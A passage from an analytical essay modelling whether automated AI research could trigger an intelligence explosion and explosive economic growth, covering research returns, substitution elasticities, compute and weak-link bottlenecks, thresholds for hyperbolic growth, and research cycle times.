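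Another error has the opposite effect. OpenAI's researchers build on work by people outside the company, whom the count of research effort leaves out. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to research on image recognition. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would show slower growth in effort and a higher r. If total effort grew three quarters as fast as OpenAI's, r would be 1.27 instead of 0.96, which would almost exactly cancel the correction for compute. However, nobody has good figures for academic compute, and methods from outside the big companies may be less useful at the scale on which those companies train.

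### Progress that needs a larger computer

Software efficiency is also hard to measure because the benefit of a new method can depend on how much compute a company has. By one estimate, the efficiency of training language models improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later removed the main innovations of those years from small models and checked how much worse training became. Even after adding published estimates for other innovations, they could account for less than a 100-fold improvement.

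Most of the missing progress came from replacing recurrent networks, an older design, with transformers. The advantage of transformers is modest in a small training run and grows with the size of the run. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the results, efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier.

Some of the progress that seems to come from researchers is therefore due to larger computers, which make existing ideas more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. If compute is 100 and algorithmic quality is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling algorithmic quality to 100 doubles capability to 10,000. Doubling it again has no effect, because there isn't enough compute to take advantage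 of the better algorithm. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could therefore keep improving algorithms indefinitely without raising capability above 10,000.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why this may be too pessimistic. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale and little reason to look for others. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute would look for different methods, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. The historical record cannot show how many such methods exist, because the companies with the best researchers were not looking for them.

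The value of r depends heavily on the growth rate assumed for algorithmic efficiency. In a rough calculation from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is exactly 1. They take the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year that cover later phases. The table keeps their assumption about effort and changes only the growth rate of efficiency.

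| Measure of algorithmic progress | Improvement per year | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pretraining, 2024 study | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| All phases, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| All phases, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.10 |

For a company whose compute has stopped growing, the first row may be more accurate than the second, because part of the progress at the frontier came from moving to larger scales. The last row could be right if most recent progress has happened after pretraining, but using it requires a matching figure for research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI systems were already doing a significant part of the research,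 effort more than tripled and r is lower than the table shows.

All five rows measure how efficiently companies train systems, but the software loop with fixed compute depends on how efficiently companies run them. Ho and Whitfill note that the two are interchangeable only if doubling the compute used to train a system also doubles the amount of research its copies can do. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of training language models doubles about every eight months and that the cost of running them halves in under four, though the second figure includes cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. If running efficiency has improved much faster than training efficiency, estimates based on training are too low.

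### Which side of 1

Even if an estimate of r is correct for the past, r may change. Forethought accepts that there is a physical limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do, and r has to fall to zero as progress approaches that limit. Some components are already close to their limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip uses half of the chip's capacity, it can improve at most twofold. Researchers may also have been making the easy improvements that became available at each new scale of compute. If so, progress would get harder more quickly once compute stopped growing.

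Nobody knows how far off the overall limit is. Forethought argues that it is probably far away, because the first systems able to automate AI research will probably have used far more computation in training than a human brain uses while growing up. This shows that learning can be much more efficient than it is now, but the improvements may still be hard to find, and r depends on how hard they are to find.

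More statistical analysis of the same historical data will not settle much of this. Ho and Whitfill instead propose experiments, such as randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and recording how much progress each group makes, or checking whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. Random budgets would separate the effect of compute from that of researchers, which historical data cannot do while both are growing. But testing a method at frontier scale requires a frontier company's chips, which few organisations have.

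Current software evidence puts r close to 1 if compute keeps growing alongside the number of researchers. It doesn't clearly show whether r is above or below 1, and values of 0.5 and 2 are both still plausible. With fixed compute, the evidence leans towards a value below 1. The estimates above 1 mostly come from counts of researchers or papers that leave out compute, and the evidence on scale lowers the estimate further, while the main upward adjustments rest on judgement. Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%. A somewhat lower probability seems right, but not one low enough to justify planning on the loop fading out.

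## When people or compute limit automated research

An estimate of r describes what happens when research effort grows as a whole. But AI research needs people, AI labour and chips for experiments, and automation would increase AI labour far faster than the other two. How much research speeds up would then depend on how well AI labour can replace whichever input is scarce.

### How easily one input replaces another

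The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company will use σ% more chips per employee. When σ is 2, it uses 2% more, so it spends a larger share of its budget on chips even though each one costs less. When σ is 0.5, it uses only 0.5% more, and the share spent on chips falls. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

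Now take a research project in which AI systems do half of the tasks and people do the other half, starting with equal amounts of human labour H and AI labour M. Together they supply

effective research labour = [½ H^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ M^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root of H × M, so a hundredfold rise in AI labour raises effective research labour tenfold. At σ = 0.5 it becomes 2/(1/H + 1/M), which approaches 2H as M grows, so more AI labour can at most double effective research labour. The table shows the multiple for several values of σ when the number of people stays the same.

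| σ | AI labour rises 10-fold | AI labour rises 100-fold | AI labour rises without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

These ceilings assume that people and AI keep the same tasks. If AI takes over more of them, people can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose people once did everything, and AI now supplies unlimited labour for the automated share f. Effective research labour can then rise by a factor of at most

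(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, automating half the tasks allows a fourfold rise. One doubling comes from the automated tasks no longer being bottlenecks, and the other comes from putting twice as many people on each remaining task. Automating 90% of the tasks allows a 100-fold rise, and automating 99% allows a 10,000-fold rise. With σ at 0.3, automating 90% allows a 27-fold rise, and automating 99% allows a 720-fold rise.

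### Tasks that only people can do

Computers can invert matrices almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones uses this example to argue that growth will not accelerate much until machines can do the vast majority of such tasks. Aghion and colleagues had already shown that growth can stay modest even if machines do nearly everything, when the remaining tasks are essential and hard to improve.

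Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same idea to a single laboratory with a fixed budget. If machines account for 20% of research spending, making them 1% better speeds up progress by 0.2%. When σ is below 1, the machines' share of spending falls as they improve, because the laboratory spends less on work that has become cheap. Each further gain in machine intelligence therefore speeds up progress less than the last, unless the machines also take over new tasks. In cancer research, for instance, an AI system might work out a protein's structure, but someone still has to test the resulting drug on cells, animals and people.

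People may also have to keep some tasks that AI could do, because they don't trust it to work unsupervised. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider this objection in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. If a quarter of tasks stayed with people and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) was one third, unlimited AI labour would raise output only eightfold. If that increase took ten years, output would grow 23% a year, less than the 30% they call explosive.

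### Weak links, past and future

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks "weak links" when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1. In their simplest example, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. They set σ at 0.3 for the American economy. Most studies they cite put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, but σ should be lower because some of the measured substitution between capital and labour comes from machines taking over new tasks.

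They also note that the share of private business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% in the dot-com years to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen.

They then suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the work people are paid for, which is about a third of the economy. If s is the share of spending that goes to the improved tasks, output rises by a factor of

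(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The result depends heavily on σ. The table uses an s of one third, and the σ in its last row is the highest value that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible for capital and labour.

| σ | Output after unlimited improvement in a third of all work |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 times as high |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times |
| 0.87 | 15 times |

The calculation assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 80% instead of 19%. The calculation also leaves out any effect of AI on research.

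To measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines did. By this measure, machines in American private business took over 1.7% of the tasks people were still doing each year between 1950 and 2023.

When people concentrate on fewer tasks, output per worker rises even if nobody gets better at any single task. With σ at 0.3, the effect is 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year. Output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew 2.3%. By this estimate, automation accounts for all of that growth, and people hardly improved at individual tasks. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

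If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity would not have happened. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered.

Much of this rests on ChatGPT's judgement of what machines could do in each decade. If the true automation rate was half as high, machines' lead over people in productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The paper is also a preliminary draft, and its numbers have changed. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) reprints a February abstract in which capital productivity grew at least 5 points a year faster than other productivity. In the March abstract, it grew 3 points a year faster than labour productivity.

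Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of automation in private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where the automation rate has been about 4%, income becomes infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both simulations, but it explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back output.

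In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks weak links are a large part of why the two groups disagree. He quotes figures from an earlier draft, in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% by then because automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume. Bayesian Investor disputes only how quickly the number of weak links falls, not the weak-links formula.

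### How fast the remaining tasks must shrink

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The formula for effective research labour gives a rough idea of what "fast enough" means. If the automated share f can change, people stop being the main constraint when

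1 − f < (H/M)^(1−σ)

With a fixed number of people, the unautomated share therefore has to shrink at least 1 − σ times as fast as AI labour grows. At σ = 0.5, a hundredfold rise in AI labour has to come with at least a tenfold fall in the unautomated share.

The next table starts with half the tasks automated, equal amounts of human and AI labour, and σ at 0.5. AI labour grows a hundredfold from each row to the next, and the table shows how many times higher effective research labour becomes.

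| Rise in AI labour | Unautomated share stays at 50% | Share halves with each hundredfold rise | Share falls tenfold with each hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 7.3 | 43 |
| 10,000-fold | 2.00 | 32 | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.00 | 128 | 400,000 |

In the last column, research labour keeps up with AI labour, so the software feedback loop works almost as if AI did everything. In the middle column, research labour rises only about fourfold per row, and faster growth in AI labour would barely change that, because people are the constraint. But a 128-fold rise is still a lot of extra research, so progress could be much faster even though failing the condition rules out an explosion.

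Past automation has been far too slow to meet this condition. If AI labour doubled every year and σ was 0.3, the unautomated share would have to fall by 38% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that it fell by 1.7% a year in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry. However, people had to design most past machines for particular tasks, whereas a more capable AI system might take over many research tasks at once.

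The effect of automating more tasks depends on how many are already automated, as well as on the speed of automation. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which machines take over 1% of today's tasks every year. With σ at 0.5 and unlimited AI labour for each automated task, the ceiling on output rises by 2.8% a year while the first half of the tasks are being automated, 8% a year over the next 40% of tasks, and 67% a year over the next 9%, so most of the gain comes near the end.

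If machines instead take over a constant percentage of the *remaining* tasks, the ceiling rises at a constant rate and growth does not explode. The historical estimates look more like this case, because the automation rate has been fairly stable since 1950 and slowed slightly after 2000. Anyone forecasting explosive growth therefore has to explain why the last tasks would be easier to automate than the record suggests. General-purpose AI might be the reason, but the historical record is not enough to confirm it.

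### Experiments need hardware

Even an AI system that could do everything a human researcher does would need chips to test its ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out the conditions for such an explosion when a company's stock of chips is fixed. In the paper, σ measures how well AI labour can replace the compute used for experiments.

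- If σ is above 1, the condition is r above 1, as in the simple software model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research effort. With Ho and Whitfill's share of about one third, r has to be above 3, which is equivalent to the cut they made in their estimates.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be below 0, in which case a fixed human staff could have produced an explosion without any AI.

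The limit could also take effect early. If labour's share is one third, the earlier table for "a third of all work" applies here. With σ at 0.5, unlimited AI researchers would raise research effort by only 50%. With σ at 0.87, they would raise it 15-fold, enough for a large burst of progress before chips ran short.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. They assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and σ should determine how much more of it the companies used per employee as a result. They used a great deal more, which gives an estimate of 2.58. That would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

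But experiments have also grown larger. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need to run some tests near the size of the leading models. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used to train its leading models. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

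The two versions give different results because they use the price of different inputs. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper while the leading models need a hundred times as much of it. A full-size experiment then costs ten times as much. In both versions, the company spends a growing share of its research budget on compute. If the input is compute, the company is spending more on something that became cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. But if the input is experiments, they became more expensive and the company spends more on them because it can't do without them, which is how buyers treat complements.

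The second version seems closer to how AI companies work. If the first were right, accounting for the size of the leading models should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. Still, the figure of −0.10 is weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so once the regression accounts for training compute, only changes in headcount determine the estimate of σ. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.

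### Fewer or smaller experiments

Better researchers might need less compute. They could choose experiments more carefully, or use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of the full size were just as informative, they could run a thousand times as many tests on the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu allow for AI researchers that can learn from smaller tests, and find that a fixed advantage does not change the conditions for an explosion. A laboratory that suddenly learned to use tests a thousandth of the size would gain a lot once, but the number of chips would later limit it again. To remove the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests. That may be difficult, because some of the most valuable methods, such as the transformer, show most of their advantage only in large training runs.

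AI can also reduce the compute that each experiment needs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. If doubling software efficiency allows twice as many experiments and twice as much AI labour on the same chips, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration is then again that r is above 1.

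This gain disappears in Whitfill and Wu's second version because companies use better algorithms to train more powerful leading models, so a near-frontier experiment takes up as large a share of a company's compute as before. But a company could hold its leading model's capability constant for a while, and its experiments would then need less compute. The compute limit is therefore weaker for research on making existing AI cheaper to run than for research on extending the frontier of AI capability.

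### Data, energy, land and regulation

Some limits cap output, while others only delay its rise. Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. They study the whole economy, but several objections also concern the supply of chips and data for AI research.

Energy and land limit how far output can grow. By one estimate, the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and built-up land covers about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output needed land in proportion, it could rise about 67-fold before using all habitable land. That would take 16 years at 30% annual growth, which would leave room for a long period of explosive growth. Physical limits on computation are much further away.

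A shortage of factories and power stations only delays growth, because companies can build more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest. Explosive growth would require twice that peak rate, which they think is possible if AI helps with the building.

Regulation can delay growth or set a ceiling on it. A limit on the size of training runs mainly causes delay, because better algorithms gradually achieve the same result with less compute. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 9 to 16 months. At those rates, a run that now needs ten times the permitted compute would fit under the limit in about two and a half to four and a half years. Restrictions on training data have a similar effect, since the human brain shows that a system can learn from much less data than today's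 AI uses. But a law that keeps people in charge of decisions in courts or hospitals sets a ceiling for as long as it lasts, because it keeps some share of the work unautomated.

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such laws would last, because the potential gains are so large. They cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got around the bans, and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. The comparison is imperfect because those bans were meant to keep a technology from foreigners, not to restrict its use at home.

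A long enough delay can also prevent explosive growth without lowering the ceiling on output. A hundredfold rise in output over ten years is growth of 58% a year, but over fifty years it is less than 10% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore take slow automation more seriously than most of the other objections, particularly if robots prove much harder to develop than software. They think the longest plausible gap between AI's first large economic effects and full automation is about 30 to 40 years.

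If AI becomes able to do most or all human work, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50%, and consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. They warn against treating the objections as independent. If very capable AI is good at finding ways around bottlenecks, most of the limits will be weak, and if it is not, several of them could hold at once.

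## From faster research to faster economic growth

An AI company can speed up its own research a great deal without making the rest of the economy grow any faster. Growth outside the company depends on two more loops besides the one in software. All three add to the supply of AI labour, which is the product of three quantities:

AI labour = money invested in chips × computing power per dollar × software efficiency

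Multiplying the first two gives compute. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, so the same chips do more AI work. In the chip-design loop, they help design better chips, so each dollar buys more computing power. This takes longer than improving software because factories have to make the new chips first. In the output loop, AI systems raise the economy's output, either by producing goods and services or by improving the technology that other industries use, and companies spend part of the extra output on more chips. This loop resembles Kremer's, except that in his the extra output supports more children.

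### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek treat the automation of production separately from the automation of research because the two affect growth differently. At present, machines and people are complements in production. A workshop that keeps buying lathes without hiring anyone will soon have idle lathes. The stock of machines can grow along with output, but the number of workers can't, so long-run growth depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. In rich countries, that technology has improved by about 2% a year.

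If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, workers no longer limit growth. Output is then A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is how many new machines each one could build in a year. Suppose A is 1, people save 30% of output and 10% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines and output then both grow 20% a year, even without new ideas. If people also keep improving the machines, growth speeds up. If A rises 2% a year, it reaches 2 after 35 years, and the stock of machines is then growing 50% a year. The growth rate keeps rising without limit but is finite at every date, which Aghion and colleagues call a Type I explosion.

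Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough as people get richer to stop growth from accelerating, because the return on saving keeps rising too. Almost all of the extra income would go to the owners of machines, and wages could rise or fall.

Growth can speed up even if machines cannot do everything. Suppose machines can build more machines by themselves, but people still have to help make consumer goods. If machines account for a third of the work in consumer goods and the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is exactly 1, consumption grows a third as fast as the stock of machines, or nearly 7% a year in the example above. Even if robots don't get better or cheaper, a robot that costs too much to replace a worker today becomes worth buying once wages have risen enough.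 So if machines that do all human work are possible at some price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable.

Automating research alone has a less certain effect, because growth then becomes hyperbolic only if r is above 1. Trammell and Korinek give reasons why r might be higher for machines than for people. A company can spend more on research by building one larger system instead of adding separate researchers, which might reduce duplicated work. A larger system might also find useful combinations of ideas that are too big for any person to hold in mind.

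They also suggest that automated research might disappoint because some of the information it needs may come only from economic activity, such as what people learn on the job. Even a vast number of brilliant AI researchers would then have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce more of that information.

The table gives their main results for the long run.

| What machines do | Further assumption | Growth |
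|---|---|---|
| All production | People keep improving technology at a steady rate | The rate keeps rising but is finite at every date |
| All production | The same, with land taking a fixed share of income | Much faster than today, at a constant rate |
| All research | r below 1, growing population | Faster than today, at a constant rate |
| All research | r above 1 | Hyperbolic |
| Both | Research gets harder, as in Jones's model | Hyperbolic |

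Trammell and Korinek doubt that research would stay the only automated activity for long, because automated researchers would speed up the development of machines for production.

### The condition for an explosion

AI will probably do some of the tasks in every part of the economy before it does all of them in any one part. Davidson and colleagues work out how much automation is enough, and where. They consider the production of goods and services (Y), research on AI software (S), research on chips (H, for hardware) and research on all other technology (A). In each sector, AI does a share f of the work that people used to do. Growth becomes hyperbolic if

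f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1−α) > 1

Each r measures the returns to research in that field. α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery, so 1−α is labour's share.

The terms come from working out how much more AI labour a 1% rise in AI labour eventually leads to.

- **Software research.** AI does a share f_S of the work, so effective research labour rises by f_S%. Multiplying by r_S converts research into technology. Software efficiency therefore rises by f_S r_S%, and AI labour rises with it.
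- **Chip research.** By the same reasoning, computing power per dollar rises by f_H r_H%.
- **Production.** Labour accounts for only 1−α of output, so output at first rises by (1−α) f_Y%. Part of the extra output pays for more buildings and machinery, which raise output again, and these rounds of investment multiply the gain by 1/(1−α). The total is f_Y%. Spending on chips rises in proportion to output.
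- **Other research.** Technology rises by f_A r_A%, and the rounds of investment again multiply the effect on output by 1/(1−α).

If the four terms add up to more than 1, each 1% increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of more than 1%, and growth accelerates. If they add up to 0.5, the first 1% leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. At 0.9, the total is 10%. As AI takes over more tasks, growth therefore rises slowly at first, then very steeply as the sum approaches 1.

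Davidson and colleagues use existing estimates of r: about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for the economy as a whole. With a labour share of 0.6, the condition becomes

f_Y + f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A > 1

If AI does the same share of the work in all four sectors, that share has to exceed 1/7.53, or about 13%. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a 2026 column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that a share of 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

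If AI does all the software research and nothing else, the sum is exactly 1, which is the boundary between steady growth and acceleration. Automating all production, or just a fifth of chip research, also gives 1. Automating all other research gives only 0.53. A task in chip research therefore counts five times as much as a task in production. (The column says about ten times, but that is the ratio of chip research to other research, 5 to 0.53.)

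AI systems write most of the code at AI companies, but this doesn't show that the economy has crossed the 13 per cent threshold, because f counts only the work that AI does in place of people. If a programmer still has to plan the code and check it, AI has taken over only part of the job. The condition also leaves out work that ordinary machines took over in the past, because α already includes their contribution. Trammell and Korinek point out that people have always found new kinds of work as machines took over old ones, so counting how many of today's tasks AI can do may overstate how close full automation is.

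### How much the threshold depends on chips

The 13% figure depends far more on r for chips than on r for software, although most of the debate about an intelligence explosion concerns software. The table shows what the condition gives for other values of r.

| r for software | r for chips | Share needed if equal in all four sectors | Share needed elsewhere if AI does all software research |
|---|---|---|---|
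| 1 | 5 | 13% | any above zero |
| 0.5 | 5 | 14% | 8% |
| 2 | 5 | 12% | none |
| 1 | 2.5 | 20% | any above zero |
| 1 | 1 | 28% | any above zero |
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 20% |

Halving r for software moves the equal-share threshold by one percentage point, while reducing r for chips from 5 to 1 more than doubles it, to about 28%. Chip research contributes 5 of the total of 7.53. That 5 is less certain than the precise threshold implies, because a different measure of chip progress gives 2.5 and, as Trammell and Korinek note, the higher figure assumes that chip research has not benefited from discoveries in other industries.

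If AI does all the software research, r for software matters much more. If it is 2, software alone is enough for an explosion. If it is 0.5, an explosion also requires AI to do 8% of the work everywhere else, or 20% if r for chips is only 1. The evidence on software is consistent with both values, so it is unclear whether automating AI companies would be enough.

The calculation also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1. If it is lower, the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe could pull the sum back below 1, unless AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks matter, so 13% is better read as a lower bound than as a prediction.

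### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate a case in which AI does all the software research and 5% of the work in the other three sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. The four terms are

0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.03 = 1.33

Software brings the sum to the threshold of 1, and automating 5% of chip research accounts for three quarters of the excess. If r for software were 0.6 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.93 and the same simulation would never reach a singularity.

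Several assumptions make the date early. All the automation happens at once, at the start. σ is 1, so the tasks people still do never become a bottleneck. Investment is high, and AI starts out growing as fast as it has in recent years, which is extremely fast by the standards of any other industry. Davidson and colleagues report that the world's stock of compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown 3.3-fold a year, and that the compute needed to train a model of given ability has fallen by about two thirds a year. Together, these trends would make AI labour grow about tenfold a year before the simulated automation begins.

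The growth in compute cannot have come mainly from the output loop, because world output has grown only a few per cent a year. Some of it came from better chips, and much of the rest from companies spending a larger share of their money on chips. A rising share can raise compute growth for a while, but the share has a ceiling. Trammell and Korinek put American spending on all information-processing equipment in 2024 at about $0.5 trillion, less than 2% of output. If that spending doubled every year while the economy grew at its usual pace, it would exceed the country's output in about six years.

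So a simulation that starts at recent growth rates takes a boom in investment as its starting point. If every process in the model ran at half the speed, the singularity would come after twelve years instead of six. The paper and its appendix also contain slower cases, with a singularity after 16 years at 15% automation and after 9 years at 20%. (The text of the May 2026 version has those two dates the wrong way round, but the caption to the figure has them right.)

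Even in the six-year case, the economy would look fairly ordinary for much of the time. If AI does 5% of the work in production and in research outside software, a 1% rise in AI labour eventually raises output by f_Y + 0.53 f_A percent, which is less than 0.08%. A hundredfold rise in AI labour then raises output by only about 42%, and a millionfold rise nearly triples it. If AI did half of that work instead, a hundredfold rise would multiply output by about 34. The effect of an intelligence explosion on the economy therefore depends mostly on how much work AI does outside AI companies.

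This makes an explosion hard to predict from economic data. Trammell and Korinek list signs that should appear before automated production transforms the economy, including rising growth and a rapidly growing share of information technology in the capital stock. They found none of these signs in data up to 2025. They add that the absence of these signs is only weak evidence against an explosion that starts in research, because it would show up in economic data only shortly before it became dramatic.

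### Why crossing the threshold gives no date

The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but not how fast. In the software loop with fixed compute, for instance, the acceleration exponent λ − β depends on both λ and r:

B = λ(1 − 1/r)

When r is only slightly above 1, B is close to zero and the singularity is far in the future. The table uses the formula from the first section, 1/(B × current growth rate), with λ = 1.

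| r | B | Years to the singularity if technology starts at 3% growth a year | Years if technology starts by tripling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0.02 | 1,700 | 46 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 370 | 10 |
| 1.3 | 0.23 | 140 | 4 |

All six cases are above the threshold, and the times range from four years to seventeen centuries. If λ were 0.5, all of these times would double. Davidson and colleagues likewise warn that an economy just past the threshold may take many decades to reach dramatic growth.

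With several loops, the date also depends on which of them pushes the sum above 1. Better software can take effect on existing chips almost immediately, but a gain that works through higher output takes effect only after companies invest that output and factories deliver. An economy could cross the threshold by automating shops and offices and still accelerate slowly for a long time. The condition also takes the automated shares as given, so it cannot be used to predict when AI will be able to do 13% of the work.

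### What land changes

Investment can increase the supply of machines and chips, but not of land. Trammell and Korinek first assume that land and other natural resources always receive 5% of income. The actual share is lower and has not been rising noticeably.

Now suppose that machines do all the production while technology improves 1% a year. The improvement raises output by 1%, and the extra output buys 1% more machines. Because land accounts for 5% of output, those machines raise output by only another 0.95%, which buys 0.95% more machines, and so on. These increases add up to 1%/0.05, so the economy grows 20% a year. With today's capital share of about a third, growth would be only 1.5% a year.

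A fixed factor can prevent growth from accelerating and still allow it to be much faster than before. Here, land holds growth at 20%, about thirteen times the earlier rate, when it would otherwise have kept rising. The difference between steady 20% growth and accelerating growth would hardly matter to people living through the first few decades.

Automating research as well restores the acceleration. If machines do all the production and r for the economy is 0.32, they need to do only about 16% of the research for growth to become hyperbolic, even when the model includes land. Land has an even smaller effect on Davidson and colleagues' condition. If land receives 5% of income, taken from labour's share, the weight on f_Y falls from 1 to about 0.92, and the equal-share threshold rises from 13.3% to 13.4%.

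Those results depend on land's share of income staying at 5%, which requires an elasticity of substitution of 1 between land and everything else. If the elasticity is lower, land and resources take a growing share as machines multiply, and output eventually rises only as fast as people or machines find ways to get more out of each hectare and tonne of ore. Growth then eventually slows if r is below 1, even when machines do all the production and research.

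For energy, short-run estimates of the elasticity are well below 1, but estimates that give companies more time to adapt are considerably higher. Trammell and Korinek suspect that natural resources have stayed cheap only because improving technology lets people use them more efficiently. They still expect that automating both production and research in the near future would bring a substantial period of accelerating growth, because the resource share would have to rise a long way from 5% before growth began to slow.

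## Why the length of a research cycle matters

In the equations so far, an improvement in AI speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a company first has to design a successor, train it, test it and put it to work. The cycle time is the time between finding an improvement and having a better system doing research. Toby Ord calls this the generation time and argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a singularity is much harder to reach once the equations include it.

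His comparison is to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a smooth curve describes the rise well enough. In AI research a step can last months or years, yet models usually still use a smooth curve. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025), for example, starts with separate update cycles and then lets the time between updates shrink to zero.

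### The same equation in steps

If dA/dt = A², with A starting at 2 and time in years, the growth rate equals A, so it starts at 200% a year and B is 1. The singularity is then 1/(1 × 2) years away, or half a year, by the formula from the first section.

Now suppose that each cycle takes a year and adds A² at the end.

| Cycles finished | A | Doublings during the cycle | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
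| 0 | 2 | | |
| 1 | 6 | 1.6 | 0.63 years |
| 2 | 42 | 2.8 | 0.36 years |
| 3 | 1,806 | 5.4 | 0.18 years |
| 4 | 3,263,442 | 10.8 | 0.09 years |

Growth is superexponential, but A never becomes infinite, because each cycle adds a finite amount to a finite number. The earlier example led to a singularity because every doubling took half as long as the one before. Here the doubling time roughly halves only once per cycle, and each cycle contains about twice as many doublings as the one before, so every cycle still takes a full year.

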